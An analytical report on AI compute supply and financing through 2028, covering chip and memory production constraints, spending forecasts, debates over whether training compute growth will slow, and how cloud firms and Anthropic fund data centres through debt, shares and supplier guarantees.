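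Broadcom's $100 billion would be about 13% of Nvidia's implied revenue, but the computing power it sells would be a larger percentage of Nvidia's, because Broadcom's profit margin is smaller. Some of the demand for TPUs from outside Google is already under contract, including 3.5 GW for Anthropic.

Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips are equal to about 0.9 million H100s. Trainium3, the next generation, has nearly twice the rated speed of Trainium2, and in February 2026 Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all of the Trainium3 supply by mid-2026. Amazon's order for 2 million Nvidia chips suggests that it is using Trainium to supplement Nvidia's chips rather than replace them.

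AMD sells the main general-purpose alternative to Nvidia's processors. In October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 GW of chips over several years, and in February 2026 it agreed to do the same for Meta. Deliveries of the first gigawatt under each deal were due to begin in the second half of 2026, so most of the volume will come in 2027 or later. OpenAI is also developing its own chip, Jalapeño.

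Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC to make their processors and buy fast memory from the same three companies. When those suppliers are working at full capacity, an extra TPU may take the place of an Nvidia chip. The designers' plans can therefore be added together only if TSMC and the memory makers can supply them all.

### Processor wafers, packaging and machines

TSMC announced in January 2026 that it would spend $52 billion to $56 billion on capital assets that year, up from about $41 billion in 2025. Most was for its most advanced manufacturing processes, and 10% to 20% was for packaging, testing and related work. Chief executive C.C. Wei told investors that the spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so he was planning for supply in 2028 and 2029.

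TSMC's output in 2027 will depend mainly on factories it decided to build in 2024 or earlier. It can still raise output by converting production lines from older processes and getting more wafers from each machine. It can also shift capacity from phone and computer chips to AI chips, but the newest designs from Nvidia, Google and Amazon all use versions of its 3-nanometre manufacturing process, so the three companies compete for the same lines.

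A shortage of advanced packaging limited Nvidia's output in 2023 and 2024, but packaging now looks like a smaller problem. Packaging lines need simpler equipment than wafer factories and can often go into existing buildings, and several companies besides TSMC can build them. 刘 reported that Nvidia has added suppliers of both packaging and substrates. Packaging's share of chip component costs had also fallen by the end of 2025, which would be surprising if it were the scarcest part.

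The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It received a record €13.2 billion of orders in the last quarter of 2025, including €7.4 billion for those machines, and forecast sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for 2026. A machine usually takes more than a year to arrive, and its owner then needs months to install and adjust it. Orders from late 2025 will therefore mostly affect chips made from late 2027 onwards, and orders placed now will mainly affect production in 2028 and 2029. ASML also sells to memory makers and for uses other than AI, so its orders are only a general sign that chipmakers expect to expand.

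### Memory

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Kress said in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia had expected and would rise further in 2027. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the July quarter, and the company expects it to fall by three or four percentage points before Nvidia's own price rises take effect.

The memory makers are building, but most of the new factories will come too late for 2027. These are the opening dates they had given by early 2026:

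| Factory | Planned opening | Main effect on AI chip supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju (M15X) | production growing during 2026 | 2027 |
| SK Hynix, Yongin, first factory | first clean room in early 2027 | 2028 |
| Micron, Idaho, first factory | first wafers in mid-2027 | 2028 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek (P5) | 2028 | 2029 |
| Micron, Idaho, second factory | end of 2028 | 2029 or later |
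| Micron, New York | 2030 | after 2030 |

The last column is an estimate. A memory wafer takes months to process, the maker then has to stack and test the chips, and customers must approve a new factory's output before using it. A factory that produces its first wafers in mid-2027 will therefore supply memory for few AI chips before 2028. The companies have a strong reason to move faster because prices are high, but they can't shorten construction by much.

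In the meantime, memory makers can convert lines that make ordinary memory to produce high-bandwidth memory. This raises prices for other buyers, because high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much wafer capacity per unit of storage, according to Micron. AI companies can therefore get more memory in 2027 by outbidding makers of phones and computers. The shortage limits AI companies' growth partly by raising memory prices, which is one reason Nvidia's costs are rising along with its sales.

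### Past gluts and present commitments

Memory makers have often expanded in good years and then lost money when demand fell. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) in 2023, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its fiscal year to August 2023. Both cut investment sharply, which is partly why supply is short now. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, is also cautious. He said in January that he was very nervous about spending so much, because a mistake would be a disaster for the company.

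Nvidia's commitments shift part of this risk from its suppliers to Nvidia. A memory maker with a signed contract can build for 2028 with less fear of another glut, but Nvidia bears the loss if its customers cut back, unless it can postpone or cancel its purchases. The $390 billion equals six times its net income in the October quarter. Misjudging demand now could cost Nvidia far more than it did in 2022, when sales of gaming chips fell and the company took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for excess stock.

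The supply commitments cover only part of a new factory's life. Of the $279 billion of commitments in July, 96% fell due by January 2029, so a plant that opens in 2028 would have at most about a year of sales under those contracts, though it might operate for decades. Later contracts may have extended the cover, since Kress said in November that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Memory makers still have good reason to hesitate over factories for 2029 and beyond. But they have already started building for 2028, so their past caution is a weaker reason to doubt that year's planned output.

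### The tightest links in 2027 and 2028

A decision made at the end of 2026 affects chip supply at very different times, depending on what it pays for:

| Decision | Rough delay | First year with a large effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More wafers from existing lines | about six months | 2027 |
| New packaging lines | about a year | 2028 |
| New machines in an existing factory | one to two years | 2028 |
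| A new wafer or memory factory | two to three years or more | 2029 or later |

Memory will probably limit production most in 2027. It accounts for most of Nvidia's new commitments, Nvidia blames it for its falling margins, and few new factories will be ready in time. Advanced wafers are also scarce, but neither limit is completely fixed. Nvidia raised its outlook by five percentage points in three months, partly because suppliers found more capacity.

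In 2028, advanced processor wafers are more likely than memory to be the main constraint on chip production, though the evidence for that year is weaker. All three memory makers are expanding, and two large factories should be contributing by then. Customers depend almost entirely on TSMC for the most advanced processors, and the capacity from its largest investments will arrive gradually during 2028 and 2029. If memory prices started to fall in late 2027 while TSMC's lines remained full, that would support this view.

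Shortages of electricity and buildings could limit growth in 2028 even if chip supply improves. When Nvidia decides which customers to supply first, it considers whether they have sites ready and money in place, which suggests that some could not use more chips if they had them.

A forecast of 2028 output has more room to be too high than too low. Suppliers can still produce less than they plan by postponing machines or leaving lines idle, but they have few ways to produce much more because it is already too late to start a new factory for that year.

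## Whether the plans are large enough to keep computing power on trend to 2028

If companies carry out their plans, the world will add about as much computing capacity in 2027 as the recent trend implies. The outlook for 2028 is weaker and less certain. Both tests below multiply growth in spending by growth in compute per dollar.

### Capacity added in 2027

TrendForce expects capital spending at nine large American and Chinese companies to grow 1.6-fold in 2027. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow 1.75-fold in fiscal 2028, which covers almost the same months. Compute per dollar has historically grown about 1.3-fold a year, and in 2025 it grew about 1.6-fold. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 1.45-fold a year since 2023 before adjusting for inflation, or 1.49-fold after. The unadjusted estimate is more suitable here because companies state their plans in current dollars.

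| Growth in spending | Compute per dollar grows 1.3× | Grows 1.45× | Grows 1.6× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6× (TrendForce) | 2.1× | 2.3× | 2.6× |
| 1.75× (Nvidia) | 2.3× | 2.5× | 2.8× |
| Spending growth needed for 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.6× |

Under both TrendForce's and Nvidia's forecasts, computing capacity falls short of the 2.5-fold trend if compute per dollar grows 1.3-fold, but exceeds it if compute per dollar grows 1.6-fold. The choice of forecast matters less, since switching from TrendForce's rate to Nvidia's adds only 9% to capacity, while raising growth in compute per dollar from 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold adds 23%.

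Evidence from 2026 supports the lower end of the range. If capacity added this year grows 2.5-fold, as the trend implies, while Nvidia's revenue grows 96%, a dollar buys only about 1.3 times as much computing power as in 2025. Higher memory prices are a likely reason for the small gain, and Nvidia is raising its own prices for 2027.

The new Rubin chips have the opposite effect, though its size is unclear. Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt is $15 billion higher for Rubin than for Blackwell, which would raise the cost of a typical one-gigawatt site from $38 billion to $53 billion if nothing else changed. A gigawatt of Rubin chips would then have to provide 1.8 times as much computing power as a gigawatt of Blackwell chips for compute per dollar to rise 1.3-fold, and 2.2 times as much for it to rise 1.6-fold. The average improvement from 2026 to 2027 will be smaller than the full gain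 from Blackwell to Rubin, because Nvidia will sell some Rubin systems in 2026 and will still be selling Blackwell systems in 2027.

TrendForce's rate may also understate growth in AI spending, since it covers everything the companies build. If a quarter of their 2026 capex is unrelated to AI and doesn't grow, a 1.6-fold rise in total capex would mean a 1.8-fold rise in AI capex. That would be enough to reach the trend if compute per dollar improves about 1.4-fold.

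Any shortfall would be small when measured in time. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the capacity added each year doubles every nine months, so a year of 2.3-fold growth would leave it about one month behind trend. The lowest result in the table would leave it two to three months behind. The plans for 2027 are therefore large enough for practical purposes, if buyers can pay for the chips and have somewhere to install them.

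### Do the cloud companies' and chipmakers' totals fit together?

Nvidia can meet its sales expectations only if its customers have budgeted enough. If its fiscal 2028 revenue reaches the implied $741 billion and data centres keep their 93% share of sales, they would account for about $690 billion. The large cloud companies bought 56% of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter. At that share, they would spend about $385 billion with Nvidia in fiscal 2028, or 30% of the $1.3 trillion that Nvidia expects the five largest to invest in 2027. The same calculation for fiscal 2027 gives 28%, so Nvidia's implied revenue would not require a large change in how cloud companies divide their budgets.

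The plans leave little slack, however. If AI takes 60% to 80% of the $1.3 trillion, and servers and networking make up 63% of an AI site's cost, the five companies have between $490 billion and $655 billion to spend on that equipment. Nvidia's $385 billion and the $100 billion or more that Broadcom expects from custom chips add up to at least $485 billion, about all of the lower figure. The companies must also pay for Amazon's and AMD's chips and for server assembly. Their budgets can cover all of this if AI's share is close to 80%, which seems likely because spending has shifted towards processors.

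The other $305 billion in Nvidia's outlook, from specialist cloud firms, governments and other businesses, is less certain because many of these buyers depend on borrowed money. At $40 billion per gigawatt, they would equip nearly 8 GW in a year, which is not out of proportion to the 5 GW that Nvidia expected specialist cloud firms alone to add in 2026. If their purchases stayed at the fiscal 2027 level, Nvidia's data-centre sales would grow about 42% instead of 75%. With compute per dollar growing 1.45-fold, the computing power Nvidia adds each year would then only double.

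Construction plans offer a separate check on the spending forecasts. In June 2026, Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres gave each site's capacity and dated plans for expansion. The listed sites held about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the chips then running worldwide. Their planned expansions between January 2027 and April 2028 add up to about 17 million, or a fifth of what the middle column of the table implies for the world in that period. Because the two shares are similar, builders had by mid-2026 already planned about as many large sites as the spending forecasts would require. More than half of the 17 million comes from four sites: Meta's Hyperion, QTS Cedar Rapids, Google's Goodnight and OpenAI's Stargate UAE. A six-month delay at one or two of them would noticeably change the total.

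### Three cases for 2028

All three cases assume that the five largest cloud companies will spend about $0.8 trillion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, roughly 1.6 times as much. They also assume that 33 million H100-equivalents will be added in 2026, which is the total if the year ends on trend, and that other buyers' spending will grow at the same rate as the five companies'. The main capacity figure in each case assumes that compute per dollar grows 1.45-fold in both years, and the range in brackets covers growth of 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold.

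| Case | Capex of the five in 2028, $ trillion | Share of world output | Capacity added worldwide, million H100-equivalents | Behind trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low: no growth | 1.3 | 1.0% | 112 (90–136) | 8 months |
| Middle: 1.25× | 1.6 | 1.3% | 140 (112–170) | 5 months |
| High: 1.6× | 2.1 | 1.6% | 179 (144–218) | 2 months |
| On trend | 2.4 | 1.9% | 208 | – |

The shares are based on an assumed world output of about $130 trillion in 2028, in line with Epoch AI's remark in May 2026 that $1 trillion would be almost 1% of gross world product. They cover only the five companies, so worldwide spending would be higher. The last row gives the spending needed if compute per dollar grows 1.45-fold.

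The low case is based on forecasts by brokerage analysts, which imply that the five companies will spend $1.0 trillion to $1.3 trillion in 2028. It uses the top of that range because the same analysts badly underestimated Alphabet's plans for 2026.

The middle case assumes that spending grows as much as Nvidia's revenue would if the company kept up for another year the pace its outlook implies for January 2028. This matches S&P Global Ratings' view that growth may slow from 2028. Nvidia's suppliers are preparing for something close to this case, though in July 2026 most of the orders were still to come.

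The high case applies TrendForce's growth rate for 2027 to 2028, though no company or forecaster has endorsed that rate for 2028. The evidence for it is that spending has recently followed its trend. In February 2026, Epoch AI extrapolated the cloud companies' past growth to predict first-quarter capex of $155.1 billion, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But forecasting one quarter ahead is much easier than forecasting two years ahead. The high case would also strain the supply of advanced wafers, because it is too late to build new factories for 2028.

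The middle case seems the most reasonable guide for now. The only combination that reaches the trend is another 60% rise in spending and a second consecutive year of 1.6-fold growth in compute per dollar. Compute per dollar has not grown that fast two years in a row in Epoch AI's data since 2023.

The world would still have a great deal of computing power if growth fell below the trend. In the middle case, the world's stock would be about 130 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and 270 million a year later. Based on Epoch AI's sales figures, AI 2027's projection for December 2027 would be about 90 million. The stock could therefore comfortably exceed that projection in 2027 and still be several months behind the current trend in 2028.

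### How long the leading developers can outgrow the world

Training compute for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, far faster than in any of these cases. The leading developers can keep that up only while their share of the world's compute rises. In an example by Josh You of Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 47% after three years and 84% after five, and would pass 100% in the sixth.

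OpenAI and Anthropic may have less time than the example suggests, because their combined share could be about 28% by the end of 2026 and the world's stock no longer triples in the middle case above. The table applies that case to the two companies, counting chips in operation and assuming that installation takes one quarter.

| End of year | Running worldwide, million H100-equivalents | Share if the two grow 4× a year | Share if they grow 3× |
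| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 42 | 28% | 28% |
| 2027 | 105 | 45% | 34% |
| 2028 | 227 | 83% | 46% |

Fourfold growth would use up nearly all the room to expand by the end of 2028. Threefold growth, which is closer to what OpenAI's forecast for 2027 implies, would leave room for roughly two more years if the world's stock of AI compute kept doubling. Google, Meta and xAI also want more compute for their own models, which shortens both periods.

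A share above 80% is unlikely. Other customers hold much of the remaining capacity under long-term cloud contracts, and You points out that taking it from them could be difficult and expensive. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 shows that one developer can buy out another's capacity, though apparently at a high price. Google and Meta also earn money from their advertising and recommendation systems, so they have little reason to shut them down to rent out the capacity. The leading developers' growth will probably start to slow well before they have taken all the capacity.

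Once developers' share of the world's computing power stops rising, their own computing power can keep quadrupling each year only if the world's stock does too. For the stock to quadruple year after year, annual additions would also have to quadruple. If compute per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.3). If compute per dollar grows 1.6-fold, spending would still have to grow 2.5-fold.

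If AI capex is $1 trillion in 2027, as You suggests, tripling it each year would require about $3 trillion in 2028, $9 trillion in 2029 and $27 trillion in 2030, which is around a fifth of world output. The first year would be even harder if supply had been growing more slowly before it. In the middle case, for example, quadrupling the stock during 2029 would mean adding about 810 million H100-equivalents, nearly six times the 140 million added in 2028. No published plan comes close to growth on this scale.

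### The case that growth can continue

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It projects that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, when the largest models would use about 10^29 operations, a thousand times as many as the leading models of 2025. It concludes that investment plans are consistent with this growth until at least 2028, and that shortages of data, chips and power can be overcome after that. It identifies investors' willingness to keep funding the growth as the main uncertainty.

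The study's projected cost for a single training cluster no longer looks extreme. The up-front hardware cost of the largest clusters has risen 1.9-fold a year and would reach about $200 billion by 2030 if that trend continued. Alphabet alone expects to spend that much on capex in 2026. The study also tested its projections against Nvidia's share price at the time, which implied that the company's annual revenue would have to reach about $200 billion. Nvidia passed that figure in fiscal 2026 and is on course for about twice as much in fiscal 2027.

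The study's forecast for training compute is harder to accept. If the cost of the largest cluster rises 1.9-fold a year and compute per dollar 1.3-fold, the cluster's computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year. In the past, longer training runs helped make up the rest of the growth in training compute, but the study expects run lengths to level off. To meet the forecast, developers would have to link several clusters, as the study predicts they will, or spend considerably more than it projects.

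The study and You's argument also conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they start from different shares. *AI in 2030* estimates that a single leading training run used about 2.5% of installed computing power, and projects that this total would grow 2.3-fold a year. Starting from such a small share, a run can grow faster than the total for a long time. On these figures, if training compute grows fourfold a year for five years, a single run would use about 40% of the total. Fivefold growth, the top of the study's range, could not last until 2030 because the share would exceed 100%. Installed capacity has since grown faster than the study projected, which allows for larger runs, but developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users.

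### Nesov's argument for a slowdown

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) reaches a similar limit from the cost of one training system. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power, or growth of 3.55-fold a year. Nesov estimates that the cost of the largest system was rising 2.35-fold a year and compute per dollar about 1.4-fold.

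| Year | Cost of the largest training system |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

Nesov considered the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, the computing power of a training system can grow only as fast as compute per dollar. Computing power would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

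Part of the gap between Nesov's $770 billion and the $200 billion in *AI in 2030* comes from Nesov's faster assumed growth. With growth of 1.9-fold a year from 2026, Nesov's method would give about $330 billion in 2030. The rest comes from Nesov's higher starting point, which looks more realistic because several companies are building sites on the scale of Abilene or larger.

Planned sites suggest that the slowdown could start earlier for single data centres. Nesov's 2028 system would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site with a dated plan on Epoch AI's list, is planned to have the equivalent of 3.7 million in January 2028. That is about a quarter of Nesov's figure and about 70% of what the largest data centre would have by then if the trend continued. A developer could link several sites to reach 15 million, but that is about as much computing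 power as OpenAI expects to have in total at the end of 2027.

Readers of the post raised two objections to Nesov's estimate of how severe the slowdown would be. One is that chips would get cheaper if demand stopped growing, because Nvidia could no longer charge such high margins. Nesov replied that removing the margins might save at most 60% of a system's cost, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward by less than three years. Another reader worked from chip production instead of budgets, and expected output to grow about 1.3-fold a year after the slowdown and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, for a total of 1.56-fold. That is faster than Nesov's 1.4-fold but still less than half the current rate.

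Nesov's argument predicts a slowdown if AI fails to earn enough to justify larger systems. That condition matters more than either objection, and revenue has grown very quickly since the post appeared. In the autumn of 2026 Nesov described a more gradual path in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*. Models with about 2 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) were possible in 2025, and models with 20 trillion in 2026. Nesov expects 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before, so on this path growth is already slowing, with no sharp break in 2028.

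### Could AI pay for faster growth?

Annual spending of $9 trillion or $27 trillion is conceivable only if AI makes the world economy much larger. *AI in 2030* cites a simplified economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work. In that model, the best policy is to raise AI investment rapidly to a double-digit percentage of world output, because the return is high. You agrees that tripling or even doubling spending from such a level would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

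The model shows that very large investment could be rational, but it assumes the capability that is in doubt. *AI in 2030* gives a more modest estimate that doubling output on half of all tasks that people can do remotely would raise GDP by 7% to 10%. For the world economy in 2028, that would be $9 trillion to $13 trillion a year. Even if the AI industry captured almost all of that gain, which no industry does, it would only roughly cover the $9 trillion needed in 2029 and would fall well short of what is needed in 2030.

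You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, calculate that if leading AI developers' revenue kept tripling every year, it would be as large as today's world economy in about six years. They do not consider this a reasonable forecast, and argue that growth must either slow before then or transform the economy.

Even a sudden acceleration would probably come too late to change 2028 much. Investors would have to see the extra growth and commit money, and suppliers would then need two to three years to build factories. Larger projects also take longer to complete, which Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* treats as a separate reason for a slowdown. AI-driven growth is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts of stagnation in the 2030s, but it barely affects the three cases above.

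### What slower growth would mean for progress

Computing power would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. In the low case, the five companies spend no more in 2028 than in 2027, yet the world's stock rises from about 130 million to 242 million H100-equivalents. If spending stayed flat in 2029 as well, the stock would grow about 1.7-fold that year. With flat spending after that, annual growth would gradually approach 1.45-fold, the rate at which compute per dollar improves. If chips also stopped improving, the same spending would still add 112 million H100-equivalents in 2029, or 46% of the stock, before subtracting any chips that owners retired.

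The effect on the largest training runs would be greater, because their compute has been growing much faster than supply. At fivefold annual growth, training compute increases tenfold in about 17 months. If it could only double each year, a tenfold increase would take 40 months, and at 1.45-fold growth, more than six years. Developers that rely on regular tenfold increases to produce a clearly better model would have to wait longer for each one or improve their models in other ways.

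Developers have other ways to improve their models. You expects no "wall" in 2029, since companies can keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute. Better algorithms let developers get more from the chips they have, and recent chips have become much better at running agents than their rated speed suggests. But algorithmic research uses a lot of compute for experiments, so slower growth in compute would probably slow that research too.

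The effect would also take time to become visible. One commenter on Nesov's post points out that developers need time to learn how to use much larger systems. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter would expect progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. The commenter also guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff today, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its current rate. On this view, the models of 2028 and 2029 will depend heavily on chips that companies have already bought or ordered, and a cut in 2028 budgets would matter most for later models.

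## Cash flow, debt and supplier guarantees

Until recently the five largest cloud companies paid for almost all their data centres with cash from their own businesses. In the 2024 financial year their debt grew by an amount equal to 9% of their capex. In the 12 months to mid-2026 the figure was 32%, according to FactSet (2026). By then Alphabet and Oracle had also begun selling new shares. The plans for 2027 and 2028 therefore depend on lenders and shareholders as well as customers.

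### When spending overtook cash flow

Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that, if trends continued, the companies' combined cash capex would overtake their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, bringing their combined free cash flow to zero. It fitted a constant growth rate to each, using official filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%.

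The exact quarter depends on the method. Starting the cash-flow trend at other points between early 2022 and mid-2023 puts the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal swings, which matter because Amazon collects much of its cash in the last quarter, moves the estimate about three months later. Epoch AI extended past trends and did not estimate how much cash the new data centres will bring in.

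It gave a date for each company as well, and two of those dates were much too late:

| Company | Expected crossing | Latest free cash flow, $ billion | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | already crossed | −5 | June–August 2026 |
| Amazon | around mid-2026 | −42.4 | 12 months to September 2026 |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −9.1 | July–September 2026 |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −2.1 | July–September 2026 |
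| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | 19.6 | April–June 2026 |

Alphabet's free cash flow was already −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, so it turned negative three quarters early. Part of the third-quarter shortfall was temporary. Working capital, the cash tied up in items such as inventory and unpaid customer bills, absorbed $17.4 billion, according to Rijo. Without that, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion and operating cash flow about $60 billion. But Alphabet's guidance implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, so free cash flow could well be negative then too.

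Meta's free cash flow turned negative a year early. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reported a legal charge of $9.9 billion in the quarter, but Meta will make the payments over about a decade. Capex explains the change better, since it rose $15.5 billion from a year earlier while free cash flow fell by $12.8 billion. Legal costs could still reduce the cash available for data centres later. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate privacy case, which the company plans to appeal.

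Amazon's spending on property and equipment has overtaken its operating cash flow, as projected. In the year to September, operating cash flow grew 29%, or about $38 billion, to $168.3 billion, while spending on property and equipment grew by $94.8 billion (Amazon, 2026).

Oracle's position looks better than it did, partly because customers are paying for some of its equipment. Its capex was 174% of operating cash flow in the year to May 2026, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra's *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*. In the following quarter, Oracle (2026) reported record operating cash flow of $23 billion, which would put the ratio at about 124%. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* shows that customer prepayments covered about $10.5 billion of that quarter's $28.5 billion of capex.

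Microsoft is the exception. It spent $39.4 billion in cash on property and equipment in the September quarter, so its free cash flow stayed positive unless operating cash flow fell by 29% or more from the June quarter. It also relies more than the others on finance leases, which cash capex does not include.

Epoch AI's combined date seems about right. If Amazon's outflow in the third quarter matched its average for the year, and Microsoft's operating cash flow matched the June quarter's, the five companies were about $11 billion short, or only about 5% of what they spent. They have raised much more than that because they also pay dividends, invest in other companies and prepare for higher spending. Alphabet alone raised $41 billion in a quarter when its capex exceeded its operating cash flow by $9 billion.

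### Where the outside money comes from

| Source | Example | $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonds and other debt | Oracle, year to May 2026 | 43 |
| | Alphabet, July–September 2026 | 28.7 |
| | Amazon, one bond issue in mid-2026 | 25 |
| New shares | Alphabet, programme announced in June 2026 | 84.75 |
| | Oracle, June–August 2026 | 20 |
| Equipment that customers prepay or supply | Oracle, total by May 2026 | 75 |
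| Leases signed but not yet started | the five cloud companies | about 820 |
| Debt of separate project companies | Anthropic's first chips and data centres | 49.7 |

These amounts can't be added together, because the $820 billion is rent that the companies will pay over many years, and developers may borrow against that same rent to build the data centres. Much of the developers' money comes from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly instead of buying public bonds. The cloud company avoids the up-front cost but has to keep paying rent even if demand falls. Oracle has signed leases of 15 to 19 years, according to FactSet, while its largest customer contract, with OpenAI, lasts five years.

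Alphabet's share programme will also provide less money for data centres than its full value. About $40 billion of it is from gradual sales, mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards. The other $44.75 billion, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, is for general purposes such as AI capex. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter and bought back none. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment.

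Investors have kept supplying money, but with some signs of resistance. Orders for Amazon's $25 billion bond were 2.5 times the amount on offer, compared with 3.2 times for its issue in March. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on October 29, the day after its results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). After a fall of that size, a company has to issue about 14% more shares to raise the same sum.

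Negative free cash flow was probably not the main reason for the fall. Search revenue grew 12%, below the 15% analysts had expected, and one fund manager told Gerut that everything except Google Cloud was the problem. Meta also reported negative free cash flow, but its revenue beat analysts' forecasts, and its shares rose more than 5% after hours that day. Shareholders seem willing to accept heavy spending while a company's main business is growing well, so a weak quarter in advertising could make AI investment harder to fund.

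### How much more the companies can borrow

Moody's warned in the summer of 2026 that capex plans could threaten credit quality at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Moody's expects free cash flow to be negative at some of these companies and lower at others, but appears to have given no date for a recovery. S&P Global Ratings expects no recovery before 2029. Neither agency sees the four largest companies as close to financial trouble.

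Oracle's finances are much weaker. S&P cut its rating on July 9 from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, because of rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Moody's rates Oracle one notch higher, with a negative outlook. Many funds are not allowed to buy bonds rated below investment grade, known as junk bonds.

A rough calculation shows how much outside money the 2028 cases would need. The five companies' latest results suggest operating cash flow of about $0.7 trillion a year. If it keeps growing 23% a year, it will reach $0.86 trillion in 2027 and $1.06 trillion in 2028. Capex of $1.3 trillion in 2027 would then exceed that year's cash flow by about $440 billion, before any dividends or share buybacks. The last column of the table below assumes that the companies borrow the whole shortfall in both years, on top of the $700 billion of debt that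 FactSet counted in mid-2026.

| Case for 2028 | Capex, $ trillion | Shortfall in 2028, $ trillion | Debt at end of 2028 ÷ operating cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Middle | 1.6 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| High | 2.1 | 1.04 | 2.1 |
| On trend | 2.4 | 1.34 | 2.3 |

Rating agencies usually compare debt with EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax and depreciation. According to FactSet, the typical downgrade threshold for the four largest companies is debt, minus cash holdings, of 1.0 to 1.5 times EBITDA. The ratios in the table are somewhat too high to compare with that threshold, because they divide debt by operating cash flow, which is usually lower than EBITDA, and don't subtract cash.

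Even so, the middle case would bring the group close to the level at which downgrades become likely, and the high case would probably take it past that. The companies could sell more shares instead, or accept lower ratings and pay more interest. Financing limits are therefore unlikely to prevent the middle case, but they could well keep spending from staying on trend in 2028. Faster growth in operating cash flow, which depends on AI revenue, would help a great deal.

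### How investors paid for Anthropic's chips and data centres

Smaller companies need help to borrow on this scale. In vendor-supported financing, investors lend money for a customer's equipment or buildings, and a supplier promises to cover part of any loss. The supplier makes a sale without lending the money itself.

According to Epoch AI, AI XPV Platform, which leases TPUs to Anthropic, can borrow up to $34.5 billion to buy the chips. It uses the rent to pay interest and repay the debt. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the chips. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* explains that the debt appears in AI XPV's accounts, not Anthropic's.

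Investors hold three classes of debt, called tranches:

| Tranche | $ billion | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee | Order of repayment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 6 | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | yes | before B |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | yes | before B |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | no | last |

The guarantee makes the debt cheaper, but by less than the 2.75-percentage-point gap between A2 and B, because part of that gap reflects A2 investors being repaid first. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. On $24 billion, the guarantee would save at most $660 million a year.

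The buildings have separate loans. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. The loans range from $1.3 billion for 168 megawatts at Abernathy to $5.7 billion for 430 megawatts at Meridian Arc. They average $10.6 billion per gigawatt, about three quarters of what Epoch AI's cost model implies for buildings, cooling and power equipment. The data-centre firm Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

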